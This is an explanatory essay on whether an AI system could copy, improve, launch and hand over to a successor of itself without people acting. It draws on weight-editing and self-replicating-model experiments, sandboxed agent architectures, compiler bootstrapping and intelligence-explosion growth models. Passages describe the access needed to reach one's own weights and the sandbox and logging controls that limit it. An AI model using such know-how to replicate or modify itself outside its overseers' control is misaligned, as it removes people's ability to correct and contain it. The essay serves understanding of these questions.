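# Can an AI system replace itself with an improved version without human intervention?

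## What the claim says and what an AI system consists of

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one still. In its fully automatic form, this idea depends on a narrower claim that an AI system could copy itself, improve the copy, start it running and let it take over, with no person acting along the way. The narrower claim covers only one round, so even if it is true, whether a second round would follow is still an open question.

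The idea is about as old as the stored-program computer. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (the London Mathematical Society), Alan Turing imagined a machine whose instruction tables, now called programs, could modify themselves until nobody would recognise them, while the machine went on doing useful calculations. Turing thought that letting a machine alter its own instructions would allow it to learn from experience, but added that "this of course does not get us very far". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a November 1999 mailing-list post headed *Re: seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, said he had invented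 the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Turing and Yudkowsky described programs that edit themselves, whereas Good's argument, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concerns a feedback process in technology and does not require any program to rewrite its own code.

### The six steps

Current definitions differ in what they require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system participates in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system from then on, including for the next improvement. A system whose engineers approve and install every change would meet this definition, because the system only has to participate. The claim that an AI system can replace itself without human intervention excludes that case, but it doesn't require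 the new version to make further improvements.

It also leaves out much of what is called self-improvement. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which sorts 1,250 papers, researchers use the term for anything from a model revising its own answer to agents that conduct AI research. Replacement requires a change that persists, but when a chatbot drafts a reply, criticises it and writes a better one, nothing lasts beyond the conversation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and distinguishes it from changes that persist and from changes to the procedures that produce later changes.

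For one round of replacement, six things have to happen:

1. The system reaches its own parts. It finds the files it consists of and has permission to read them.
2. It copies them to a place with enough room, so that a mistake does not destroy the original.
3. It changes the copy. The change may be to program code or to the model, or it may be a whole new model that the system trains to take the old one's place.
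4. It tests the copy, and some rule decides whether the changed version should replace the current one.
5. It starts the copy on hardware that can run it. (Testing already means running the copy for a while on trial problems. Starting it means running it as a lasting service.)
6. It hands the work over. Requests, files, permissions and unfinished tasks go to the successor, and the predecessor stops or moves aside.

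Improving a model is research, and a system may not be good enough at it. Copying files is routine work that any system able to type commands can do, unless it lacks permission. Research skill does not help much if permission is missing. So a system's ability to do one step is weak evidence that it can do the next.

### The parts of an AI system

Yudkowsky's definition refers to source code, but very little of what a present-day AI system can do is written in its source code. It therefore matters what the system's "own parts" are. They are the weights, the software that runs the model, the machines, and the harness.

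A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers called weights. Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026, has about 27 billion weights, arranged in named tables (tensors) across 64 layers. It is an open model, meaning that anyone can download it, and Qwen's repository contains the weights and configuration files. *Qwen3.5-27B-quantized.w4a16* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the model's size as 51.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

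A file of weights needs serving software to run. The software loads the weights into the memory of a GPU (a graphics processor, which does many multiplications at once), accepts requests, does the arithmetic and sends back tokens. vLLM is one free program of this kind. The instructions in its *Qwen3.5-27B* specify one H200 or two H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, to run the model at its normal precision of 16 bits per number. Once vLLM is installed, one typed command starts the server.

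A model served this way only turns text into text. The harness is the ordinary program around it that lets it act. It sends the model its instructions, and when the reply contains code, for example, it runs the code and sends the result back as more text. It also keeps notes and handles conversations that outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes harnesses as collections of assumptions about what the model cannot do alone. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its text limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the text and start afresh. Such assumptions can become outdated when a better model arrives. That makes the harness an obvious place to look for improvements, and programmers can read it, unlike the weights.

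### Training, running, and why a model does not see its weights

Running a model does not change its weights. In one forward pass, the serving software runs the text so far through all the layers to get the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats.

Training adds a calculation in the other direction. The training program compares the model's output with the target output and works out, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the error. This list of directions is called the gradient. Another program, the optimiser, then moves each weight a little in the right direction, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. Developers normally train the model first, then freeze the weights and put it into service. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, attribute this separation to the tools that training needs and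 a server that only answers questions does not: gradients, extra stored numbers for the optimiser, and a separate software pipeline.

A model that is answering questions therefore receives only text, and that text does not contain its weights. Its output is also text. If a model writes that it has set some weight to zero, the weight does not change unless a harness turns that sentence into an operation on a file. Even then, the running model stays the same until something loads the changed file, because the server read the original file when it started and now computes from the copy in GPU memory.

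The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows some of what is needed to get around this. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a programming session with the names and shapes of its tensors, functions to load a tensor and save a changed one, and 3,000 practice math problems with answers. The model could run code 200 times and make 20 requests to run the weights on problems or texts of its choice. The researchers told it in the opening message that the weights were its own. Their framework loaded each edited version into the serving software for testing, while the model doing the editing kept its original weights throughout the session.

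Access was not enough, though. The researchers gave the same tools to a model from the same family with 2 billion weights, but in 160 turns it edited nothing and at one point described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

### One rented machine and one data centre

How hard the six steps are depends heavily on where the parts are. Two cases mark out most of the range.

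In one arrangement, someone rents a single machine with an H200 GPU, downloads Qwen3.5-27B, and runs it under vLLM with a small harness. The weights, the serving software and the harness are then all files on the same disk, and a program with the renter's permissions can read, copy or overwrite any of them.

Fan and colleagues' sessions were close to this. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU, and the best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. The model made the change, did much of the testing, and decided whether to submit the result, and the framework did the rest. The framework refused any code that used the network, started another process or loaded a model, so the model could not have started its own successor. The replacement happened only in the researchers' records, which listed each submitted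 edit as the "model in use", while every new session started from the original weights. But in nine of the sessions, on models of several sizes, nothing prevented the model's code from opening other files on the machine, and the researchers had to check all 573 runs of code to establish that none had opened a weight file directly.

The other case is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, such as Claude, which its developer serves from data centres. Customers send text and get text back, and the weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the company's service for running agents. The harness that calls the model runs separately from the code that the model writes. That code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment designed to have no access to the customer's passwords and keys. A log of every model call, tool call and result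 connects the two, and the programs can add to this log but not rewrite it. Anthropic operates the whole loop on its own infrastructure.

An agent in that sandbox can edit any files there, but its own harness is not among them. There is no reason for the weights to be there either, since the harness reaches the model by calling it. The more capable of the two systems therefore has less access to its own components. However, the layout would make the last step easier for anyone who did have access, because Anthropic can reconstruct a run from the log at any point, so a new process could continue the work where an old one left off.

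### What "improved" means, and what makes it the same system

A successor can be better in at least five ways, and it may well be better in one and no different in the others.

An improved version can use less memory. The version of Qwen3.5-27B on the Hugging Face page stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces its size to 17.3 gigabytes with no loss of accuracy on average. According to vLLM, a model this compressed runs on one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. An improved version can also be faster, for instance through a vLLM setting that has the model predict more than one token at a time. An optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine code that does the same thing with less time or memory, makes only these two kinds of improvement. An improved version can also be more accurate, like the model in the weight-editing experiment. The largest gain there came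 from adding 0.5 to one set of numbers in many of the layers, after which fewer answers reached the length limit before coming to a conclusion. Finally, an improved version can do something new. For example, a harness that adds a web browser lets a system look things up without changing its weights.

The fifth way is to be better at making successors, and the larger idea depends on it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves. Buying more memory does not count by his standard, though engineering a faster type of memory would. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the same distinction, between improving at a task and improving the capacity to improve. The first does not guarantee the second. A model that finishes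 more of its mathematics answers may be no better at editing weights. Fan and colleagues left that experiment for later, and none of their edited models went on to edit itself.

Two complications apply to all five. Yampolskiy notes that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. A successor also has to be better than the system it replaces, not just better than it was itself before being changed. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues had the 27B model repair a copy of itself that they had deliberately damaged. The copy solved none of 200 unseen problems before the repair and 33% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but the undamaged model solved 58.5%, so the repaired copy would still be a worse܂ replacement.

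After a few rounds of self-improvement, most of the original code may be gone, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" refers to at that point. He answers that such a system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process of improvement feeds back into itself, and "auto-improvement" would do just as well.

For the question of replacement, a successor counts as a version of the same system if the predecessor produced it and it takes over the predecessor's work. A newly trained model that shares no weights with the old one can count, and so can the old weights in a rewritten harness. A small model that Claude trains for a customer does not count, however good it is, because Claude continues to do its own job.

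## How an optimising compiler differs from a self-improving system

Compilers have compiled themselves for decades without becoming more capable by doing so, because a compiler must preserve the behaviour of the program it compiles. The process still seems to fit this description of replacement. After someone types one command, the compiler reads its own source code and produces a faster version of itself, which does the old one's job from then on.

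### What a compiler leaves unchanged

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Suppose a programmer writes this function in the language C to convert days into seconds:

```c
int seconds(int days) {
    int hours = days * 24;
    int unused = days * 7;
    return hours * 60 * 60;
}
```

An optimising compiler will produce machine code that corresponds to a shorter function:

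```c
int seconds(int days) {
    return days * 86400;
}
```

The compiler has removed the line whose result is never used and has multiplied 24, 60 and 60 together in advance. The new version does one multiplication each time it runs instead of four, and it gives the same answer as the original for any number of days.

A change like this is behaviour-preserving, which means that the original program's output P(x) and the changed program's output P′(x) are equal for every input x. Running time and memory use do not count as output, so the compiler can reduce them.

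The rule also applies to mistakes. If the programmer had typed 23 instead of 24, the compiler would have produced code that multiplies by 82,800, which would have been a correct translation of the mistaken program. The compiler has no information about what the function is for. The source code and the rules of the language determine what counts as a correct result.

Compilers contain bugs, so they sometimes break the rule. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a computer-checked proof that it preserves behaviour. Roughly, the proof shows that if the rules of C define what a program means, any translation CompCert produces behaves in a way those rules allow. The proof leaves out a few steps at the start and end of compilation, such as the final assembly of the machine code. Otherwise it covers all such programs in advance, so nobody has to test each translation.

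A compiler can therefore be provably correct, but no compiler can always find the shortest possible machine code. All programs that print nothing and run forever behave identically, and the shortest code for them is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. A compiler that always found the shortest code would turn every one of these programs into that instruction. Anyone could then find out whether a silent program ever stops by compiling it and checking for that instruction, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all programs. Every compiler thus misses some improvements, so a better one can always be written, but running a compiler on itself does not produce it.

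### Three builds of GCC

GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a widely used free compiler that can compile its own source code. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its manual, the normal way to build it on a new machine is to build it three times:

1. Whatever compiler the machine already has translates GCC's source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. The stage 1 compiler translates the same source code. The result is the stage 2 compiler.
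3. The stage 2 compiler translates the same source code again. The result is the stage 3 compiler.

Stage 1 and stage 2 come from the same source code, so they should do the same thing. Their machine code can differ, because different compilers produced it. If the machine's old compiler was poor at optimising, stage 1 will be slow and stage 2 will be faster.

Stage 3 brings no further gain. The stage 1 compiler builds stage 2 from GCC's source, and the stage 2 compiler builds stage 3 from the same source. If the stage 1 and stage 2 compilers behave identically, stage 2 and stage 3 should be identical, and the build compares them to check. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write their own operating systems, explains that this comparison is the reason for the third build, since the second has already produced the fast compiler. If the comparison fails, GCC's installation instructions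 tell users to investigate and report it, because a failure normally means that the stage 2 compiler has translated GCC incorrectly.

A compiler benefits only once from compiling itself. A fourth or fifth build would produce the same file again, and any difference would be a bug. Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, is meant to keep producing improved versions in later rounds. GCC improves from year to year because its developers write new optimisations into the source code.

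### A compiler that works to a deadline

Yudkowsky distinguished a "self-optimizing compiler" from a seed AI as early as September 1999, in a mailing-list post, partly by asking what extra speed would do for each program. He thought extra speed had changed the kind of thinking the chess computer Deep Blue could do. With a small self-improving program by Mike Perry, which the list was discussing, more speed "just got you the same results faster".

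He returned to compilers in November 2008, in a series of blog posts about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. He argued that a compiler must not change what a program does, so when it compiles itself, it gets faster but no better at finding improvements. GCC's three builds illustrate this.

He then pointed out that a compiler with far more possible speedups to try than time to try them would be an exception. It searches until its time runs out and then applies whatever it has found. A faster copy of this compiler gets further through the search, so it finds more speedups and produces different machine code. Stage 2 and stage 3 would no longer match. Each compiled program still does what its source code requires, but the compiler's output now depends on its speed, which the definition of behaviour leaves out.

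Yudkowsky worked out how much this would help. Suppose that the first search makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. Let s be the speed of the current version, with the original at 1. In the same time, a compiler with speed s does s times as much searching as the original did, so it finds a gain of 0.2 × s. The speed of the next version is therefore

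s(next) = 1 + 0.2s

Starting from 1, the speed goes to 1.2, then to 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.24, then to 1.248. The successive gains are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each a fifth of the one before. The speed approaches 1.25, the solution of s = 1 + 0.2s, so however many times this compiler compiles itself, it never becomes more than 25% faster than the original.

Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and it probably overstates how much the compiler would improve. A search tends to find the easy speedups first, so doubling the search would usually yield less than twice the gain.

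### The gain ratio

The number that matters here is the gain ratio k, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible in the next round. In the example it is 0.2. With a constant k, the speed after n rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

If k is below 1, this sum approaches 1/(1 − k) and never exceeds it. If k is 1, every round adds as much as the round before, so the sum grows without limit. If k is above 1, each round adds more than the round before. The table gives the speed relative to the original for five values of k.

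| k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 18.5 | none |

In this formula the first gain equals k. More generally, if the first gain is g and each later gain is k times the one before, the gains add up to g/(1 − k).

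The letter k comes from nuclear physics. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. With a k of 0.9994, about 0.1 per cent lower, a chain started by one neutron would die out after about 1,667 neutrons in total.

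A reactor repeats the same event, so physicists could calculate its k in advance. Software improvement is less regular because, as Yudkowsky notes in the same post, nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, and each round needs a new idea. The k of a self-improving system would therefore be an average over very different steps. It could fall as the good ideas ran out, so a high k in one round would not guarantee a high k in the next.

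*Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 2008) compares a self-optimising compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year, and believes he has discovered compound interest. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, because he spends the $100,500 he now receives each year. Similarly, the compiler speeds itself up once, and the extra speed leads to no further improvement. If the man instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year, to about $219,000 after 20 years.

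### Hanson's objection to "recursion"

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson, who was debating the subject with Yudkowsky, objected that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means that growth accelerates, then someone has to show that a process accelerates before calling it recursive. If it means that several factors form a loop in which each helps the next to grow, then there are many such loops, and some of them do not accelerate. Under either definition, the word alone does not establish that growth will be fast. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include.

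Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither of these. By "adding a recursion" he meant replacing a curve that relates progress to time, y = F(t), with dy/dt = F(y), so that the progress made so far determines the speed of further progress. He agreed that this need not lead to acceleration. If F is flat or has a ceiling, the process gets stuck, which he said is why self-optimising compilers do not take off. Hanson answered that on this definition a process either has a recursion or lacks one, so Yudkowsky could not also describe Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky said he had meant that Engelbart's tools did not speed up his engineering enough for him to develop the next round of tools.

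Hanson was right about the word "recursion", but Yudkowsky's last answer is about an amount, which k measures. Once they put it this way, they no longer need to agree on what the word means. They need to know whether k is above or below 1 for a particular system, which they can't learn from a definition.

The research group Forethought has since stated the condition for acceleration in a way that accepts Hanson's point. According to its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a loop in which outputs create more inputs is not enough. Each doubling must also take less time than the one before, even though the increase is twice as large.

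One of Yudkowsky's own examples meets this condition. In 2008 he guessed that if Intel's engineers got computers from ten years in the future, chips would improve only slightly faster, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, and the first doubling of speed took 18 months, the next would take 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months. The sum is the same as before, but now the waiting times shrink instead of the gains. On paper the speed becomes infinite after three years, which Yudkowsky did not think was physically possible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where such a process would depart from the formula. Each round of improvement probably takes some minimum time, and once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth can still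 be very fast, but the speed stays finite.

### Improvements that are hard to classify

Some improvements to software and to AI models look like a compiler's work in one respect and like self-improvement in another.

Profile-guided optimisation, which GCC can apply to itself, is the closest an ordinary compiler comes to self-improvement. The build first produces a version of GCC with counters in it. As this version compiles some code, the counters record which instructions run most often and which way each branch usually goes. The build then compiles GCC again, using these records to decide which parts to optimise most. In experiments with an old version, GCC 3.3, the rebuilt compiler compiled C programs about 7% faster. Although it was rebuilt using data about its own operation, the faster GCC still produces the same machine code from the same source. A second set of counts would look much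 like the first, so repeating the process would gain little.

Compressed weights, like those in the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, also seem to do the same work with less memory. This compression, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few values, only 16 with 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so for some inputs the compressed model will pick a different word, and everything it writes after that word may differ too. Average accuracy can stay the same, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B, even when many answers change, as long as about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. So quantisation saves memory, as a compiler might, but does not preserve behaviour. An engineer has to decide how much change to accept, a decision that GCC's developers never have to make when they compare stage 2 with stage 3.

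AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini language models rewrite programs, is harder to classify because some of its improvements benefit its own parts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores candidates. The language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the results. Only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the collection from which the next round starts.

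Several results in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) are the kind of optimisation a compiler makes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini models rely on, which made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up some low-level graphics-processor code by up to 32.5%, although compilers had already heavily optimised code of this type. This fits the proof that no compiler is perfect, since a different kind of search found speedups that compilers had missed.

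Unlike GCC, AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models that do its own searching, but this feedback loop is weak. The two figures imply that the matrix multiplication took up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. Even if it took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter, so the next gain has to come from elsewhere in the code. For k to reach 1, a Gemini model that arrived 1% sooner, or trained for 1% longer, would have to help AlphaEvolve find another 1% gain that it would otherwise have missed. If k were 0.5, which would already be high, an initial 1% gain would lead to a total gain of 2%.

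A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists further uses. AlphaEvolve suggested new compiler strategies that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%, and proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The quality improvement goes beyond what a compiler does, because a better model gives different answers.

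The largest speedups come from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, described in *When AI builds itself*. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

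A self-improving system's task resembles an optimising compiler's, but the system has more freedom because its changes have to pass checks rather than preserve the program's behaviour. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. By default, GCC will not reorder such a sum because the output would change. Someone speeding up training code can reorder it if the trained model turns out just as good.

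Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not mean Claude can make the company's own training 52 times as fast, since the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative. In less than a year, Claude became far better at finding speedups, an ability that a compiler does not gain by compiling itself. Claude improved because Anthropic trained new models, not because it took this test, and the code it sped up was for a small model that had no part in that training. Estimating k from these results would require knowing how much of the rise from 3 to 52 came from work that earlier versions of Claude did on the training of later ones.

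### When "the same work for less" becomes "more work for the same"

Any saving in computing resources can increase the amount of work done if the freed resources are used. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The individual jobs are unchanged, but the same machines now complete more of them.

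Saving time lets a system complete more jobs, but it improves the system's ability only when the freed time goes into work where more effort gives a better result. A chess program that has twice as long to think will usually find better moves, whereas a company that calculates its payroll twice as fast gains nothing by calculating it twice. Yudkowsky raised this issue in 1999 when he asked what extra speed does for a program. His compiler with a deadline can use freed time to get better results, unlike an ordinary compiler.

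A training run is like a compiler with a deadline, because it stops when the budget runs out and the result would usually be better if it could continue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two ways a company can use more efficient training. It can produce a model that performs as well as the last one for less money, as OpenAI mostly did when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Or it can spend as much as before and train a larger model, which may have abilities that the earlier one lacked. So a speedup that doesn't change the training code's output can still lead to a successor that behaves differently, if someone then runs the code for longer or on a larger model. The line between optimisation and self-improvement is therefore sharp for a single program, but for an AI system as a whole it depends on how the savings are used.

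Efficiency gains alone may not take self-improvement very far. Ord points out that in many recent mathematical models of AI research only computational efficiency grows, so they describe an "efficiency explosion", with ever more AI workers of the same ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if more workers could always substitute for better ones, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his model, the AI cannot do some research tasks, and these eventually hold up the rest of the research, however efficient the AI becomes.

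In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating without more computers or people only if two returns both exceed 1, one for software efficiency and one for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that if twice as many researchers make software twice as efficient, the returns are 1, and if they make it four times as efficient, the returns are 2. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

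Returns play a similar role to k, but a k below 1 means that the compiler's improvement reaches a ceiling, while returns below 1 in Tadepalli's model mean that improvement continues without a ceiling but more and more slowly. The estimates of returns are also shaky, because existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the data and models behind earlier estimates as flawed. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training, either of which could hold progress back. For the kind of improvement most like a compiler's, the best available figure is too close to 1 to show whether returns to AI research are above or below it.

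### Where the standard of correctness comes from

A compiler can work unattended because someone else has already defined what a correct result is. The source code and the rules of the programming language together determine the right output for every input. If the compiled program produces a different output, the compiler is wrong, and nobody has to consider whether the new output might be better.

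AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's test also take their standards from outside, but these standards cover less. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. Anthropic fixes the goal and the correctness checks before Claude starts. An evaluator scores only what its author thought to measure, and checks catch only the faults they were written to detect. This works well when the goal is easy to state, such as running faster while still passing the checks.

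A more capable successor must sometimes give different answers from its predecessor. The predecessor's answers then no longer serve as the standard, because a difference may be an improvement or a fault. For mathematics problems with known solutions, an answer key can settle which it is, and this is how Fan and colleagues could tell that their edited model had improved. But if the old and new versions select different experiments as worth running, there is no answer key. The predecessor could write its own test, but any mistake in how it judges experiments would also be in the test, and a successor with the same mistake would pass.

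## Making a working copy

A copy is correct if it matches the original exactly, which is a simpler standard than the other steps of replacement have. But it is not obvious that a program can copy itself at all. To print its own text, a program seems to need that text stored inside it, but then the stored text would have to contain itself, and so on without end.

### How a program can print itself

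Programmers found a way around this in the 1960s. A program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code is now known as a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves. This one is in the language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` for a single percent sign, and `%r` for the gap where the template's own text belongs.

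The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is identical to the two lines above. The program avoids endless nesting by storing the text once and using it twice, as the template and as the filling.

With a small change, the program prints a different version of itself:

```python
n = 1
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
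```

This prints the same program with `n = 2` in the first line. That program prints one with `n = 3`, and so on. If `n` set how many moves ahead a chess program looked, each version would look further ahead than the one that printed it, but would take longer to do so.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works very generally. By his recursion theorem, for any computation on the text of a program, such as counting its letters or changing some of them, there is a program that does this computation on its own text. More formally, for every computable function Q with two inputs there is a program e whose output for any input y is Q(e, y). A quine is the case where Q returns e. So it is logically possible for a program to work on a complete description of itself. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a Q that improves programs, and someone has to find one first.

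A program on an ordinary computer can also read the file that contains it. People who write quines regard this as cheating, but it is the obvious method for an AI system with access to its own files. It works for a model with billions of weights as well as for a two-line Python program.

John von Neumann solved the same problem for machines in the 1940s. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that operates the other two. It also carries a description of these three parts. The controller has the constructor build a new set of parts from this description and the copier duplicate it, then puts the duplicate into the new machine. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) summarises the requirement as a description that is used twice, once to build the offspring and once to be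 copied into it. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

In his lectures of the late 1940s, von Neumann discussed whether a machine can build another at least as complex as itself. He thought it could if it was above a certain level of complexity. Below that level, as with machine tools that make parts, he thought the product was simpler than its maker. A machine must contain the plan for what it builds as well as the tools to carry out the plan, which seems to imply that this is true of all machines. If it were, self-improvement would be impossible.

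His own machine is above that level. Suppose its description covers the constructor, the copier, the controller and one extra device. The constructor builds whatever the description specifies, so the new machine has the extra device, which its parent lacked. It also has a copy of the description, so its offspring will have the device too. This leaves open where the description of the extra device came from. Von Neumann pointed out that random changes to a description would act like mutations, which usually do harm.

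The objection is right on one measure of complexity, which information theorists define as the length of the shortest program that prints a text. A program that runs without input cannot print anything much more complex than itself by this measure, because the program is already a short way of producing the output. But the measure doesn't cover speed or ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a program that contains only those rules can work out perfect play for every position with a handful of pieces left, given enough computing time. A successor with these results stored in a table would play such endings instantly and perfectly, though nothing but computation had been added to the original program.

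This limit applies only to a program that receives no input, and even then only to one kind of complexity. Training data, experimental results and an evaluator's scores all add information that the system did not already contain. How far a real AI system can improve depends on how much useful data and computing time it has.

### Language models that write the next model's training program

Hintze, who works at Dalarna University in Sweden, built von Neumann's scheme out of language models in 2026. A model that is answering questions cannot see its own weights, so his models write out a program that trains a new model. One generation goes like this:

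1. A controlling program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the text as a Python program in an empty folder. The text writes a training program, and the box starts it.
2. The training program creates a new model with random weights and trains it to write out the original text when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the new model this prompt. Whatever the model writes is the text for the next generation.

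The text is therefore both a program to run and the material to learn. Because the model chooses each character with some randomness, it occasionally makes copying errors, which act as mutations. The box blocks access to the network and to other models' folders, so no model can simply copy its parent's file.

The simplest text that works is 1,791 bytes long, less than a page. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it while working as Hintze's coding assistant. The text trains a model with about 1.2 million weights, less than a twenty-thousandth as many as Qwen3.5-27B. Hintze followed it for three generations and had each model write the text 20 times. The models made 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, or 72% overall. The other 17 copies all failed, because almost any wrong character breaks a program. In one, an error in a file name kept the box from finding the trained model.

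Hintze then added comments, which Python ignores, to the text so that some errors would be harmless. One model changed a word in a comment. All 20 of its children had the changed word, and so did all 20 children of one of them. Models thus pass on errors that do not break the program.

Hintze sent a description of the box to 34 other models to find out which of them could write such a text. Each model had up to five attempts within a conversation and received an error report after every failure.

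| Group | Models tried | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Laguna S 2.1, Nemotron 3.5 Super |
| Open models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Models with up to 30 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits and run locally | 18 | none |

Not all the failures show a lack of ability. One flagship model was unavailable, and Grok 4.7 replied with plans but no code. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, which had written the original text.

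These tiny models learn their own text and little else. When Hintze had a real language model with 0.6 billion weights train a child, the child learned to copy the text almost perfectly but picked up only part of its parent's knowledge.

### Improvement by selection

The next experiment started from a deliberately bad copier, which reproduced its text exactly about 5.5% of the time. Each model in a population of 100 had the same amount of computation and used whatever was left after training to make offspring. After 16 generations, the models that still worked made exact copies 92% of the time. The improvement came from two mutations, one that made the models slightly larger and one that made them learn faster.

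The result depended on the rule for choosing parents. In an earlier version, Hintze favored parents that used the least training. A mutant that barely trained its model soon took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

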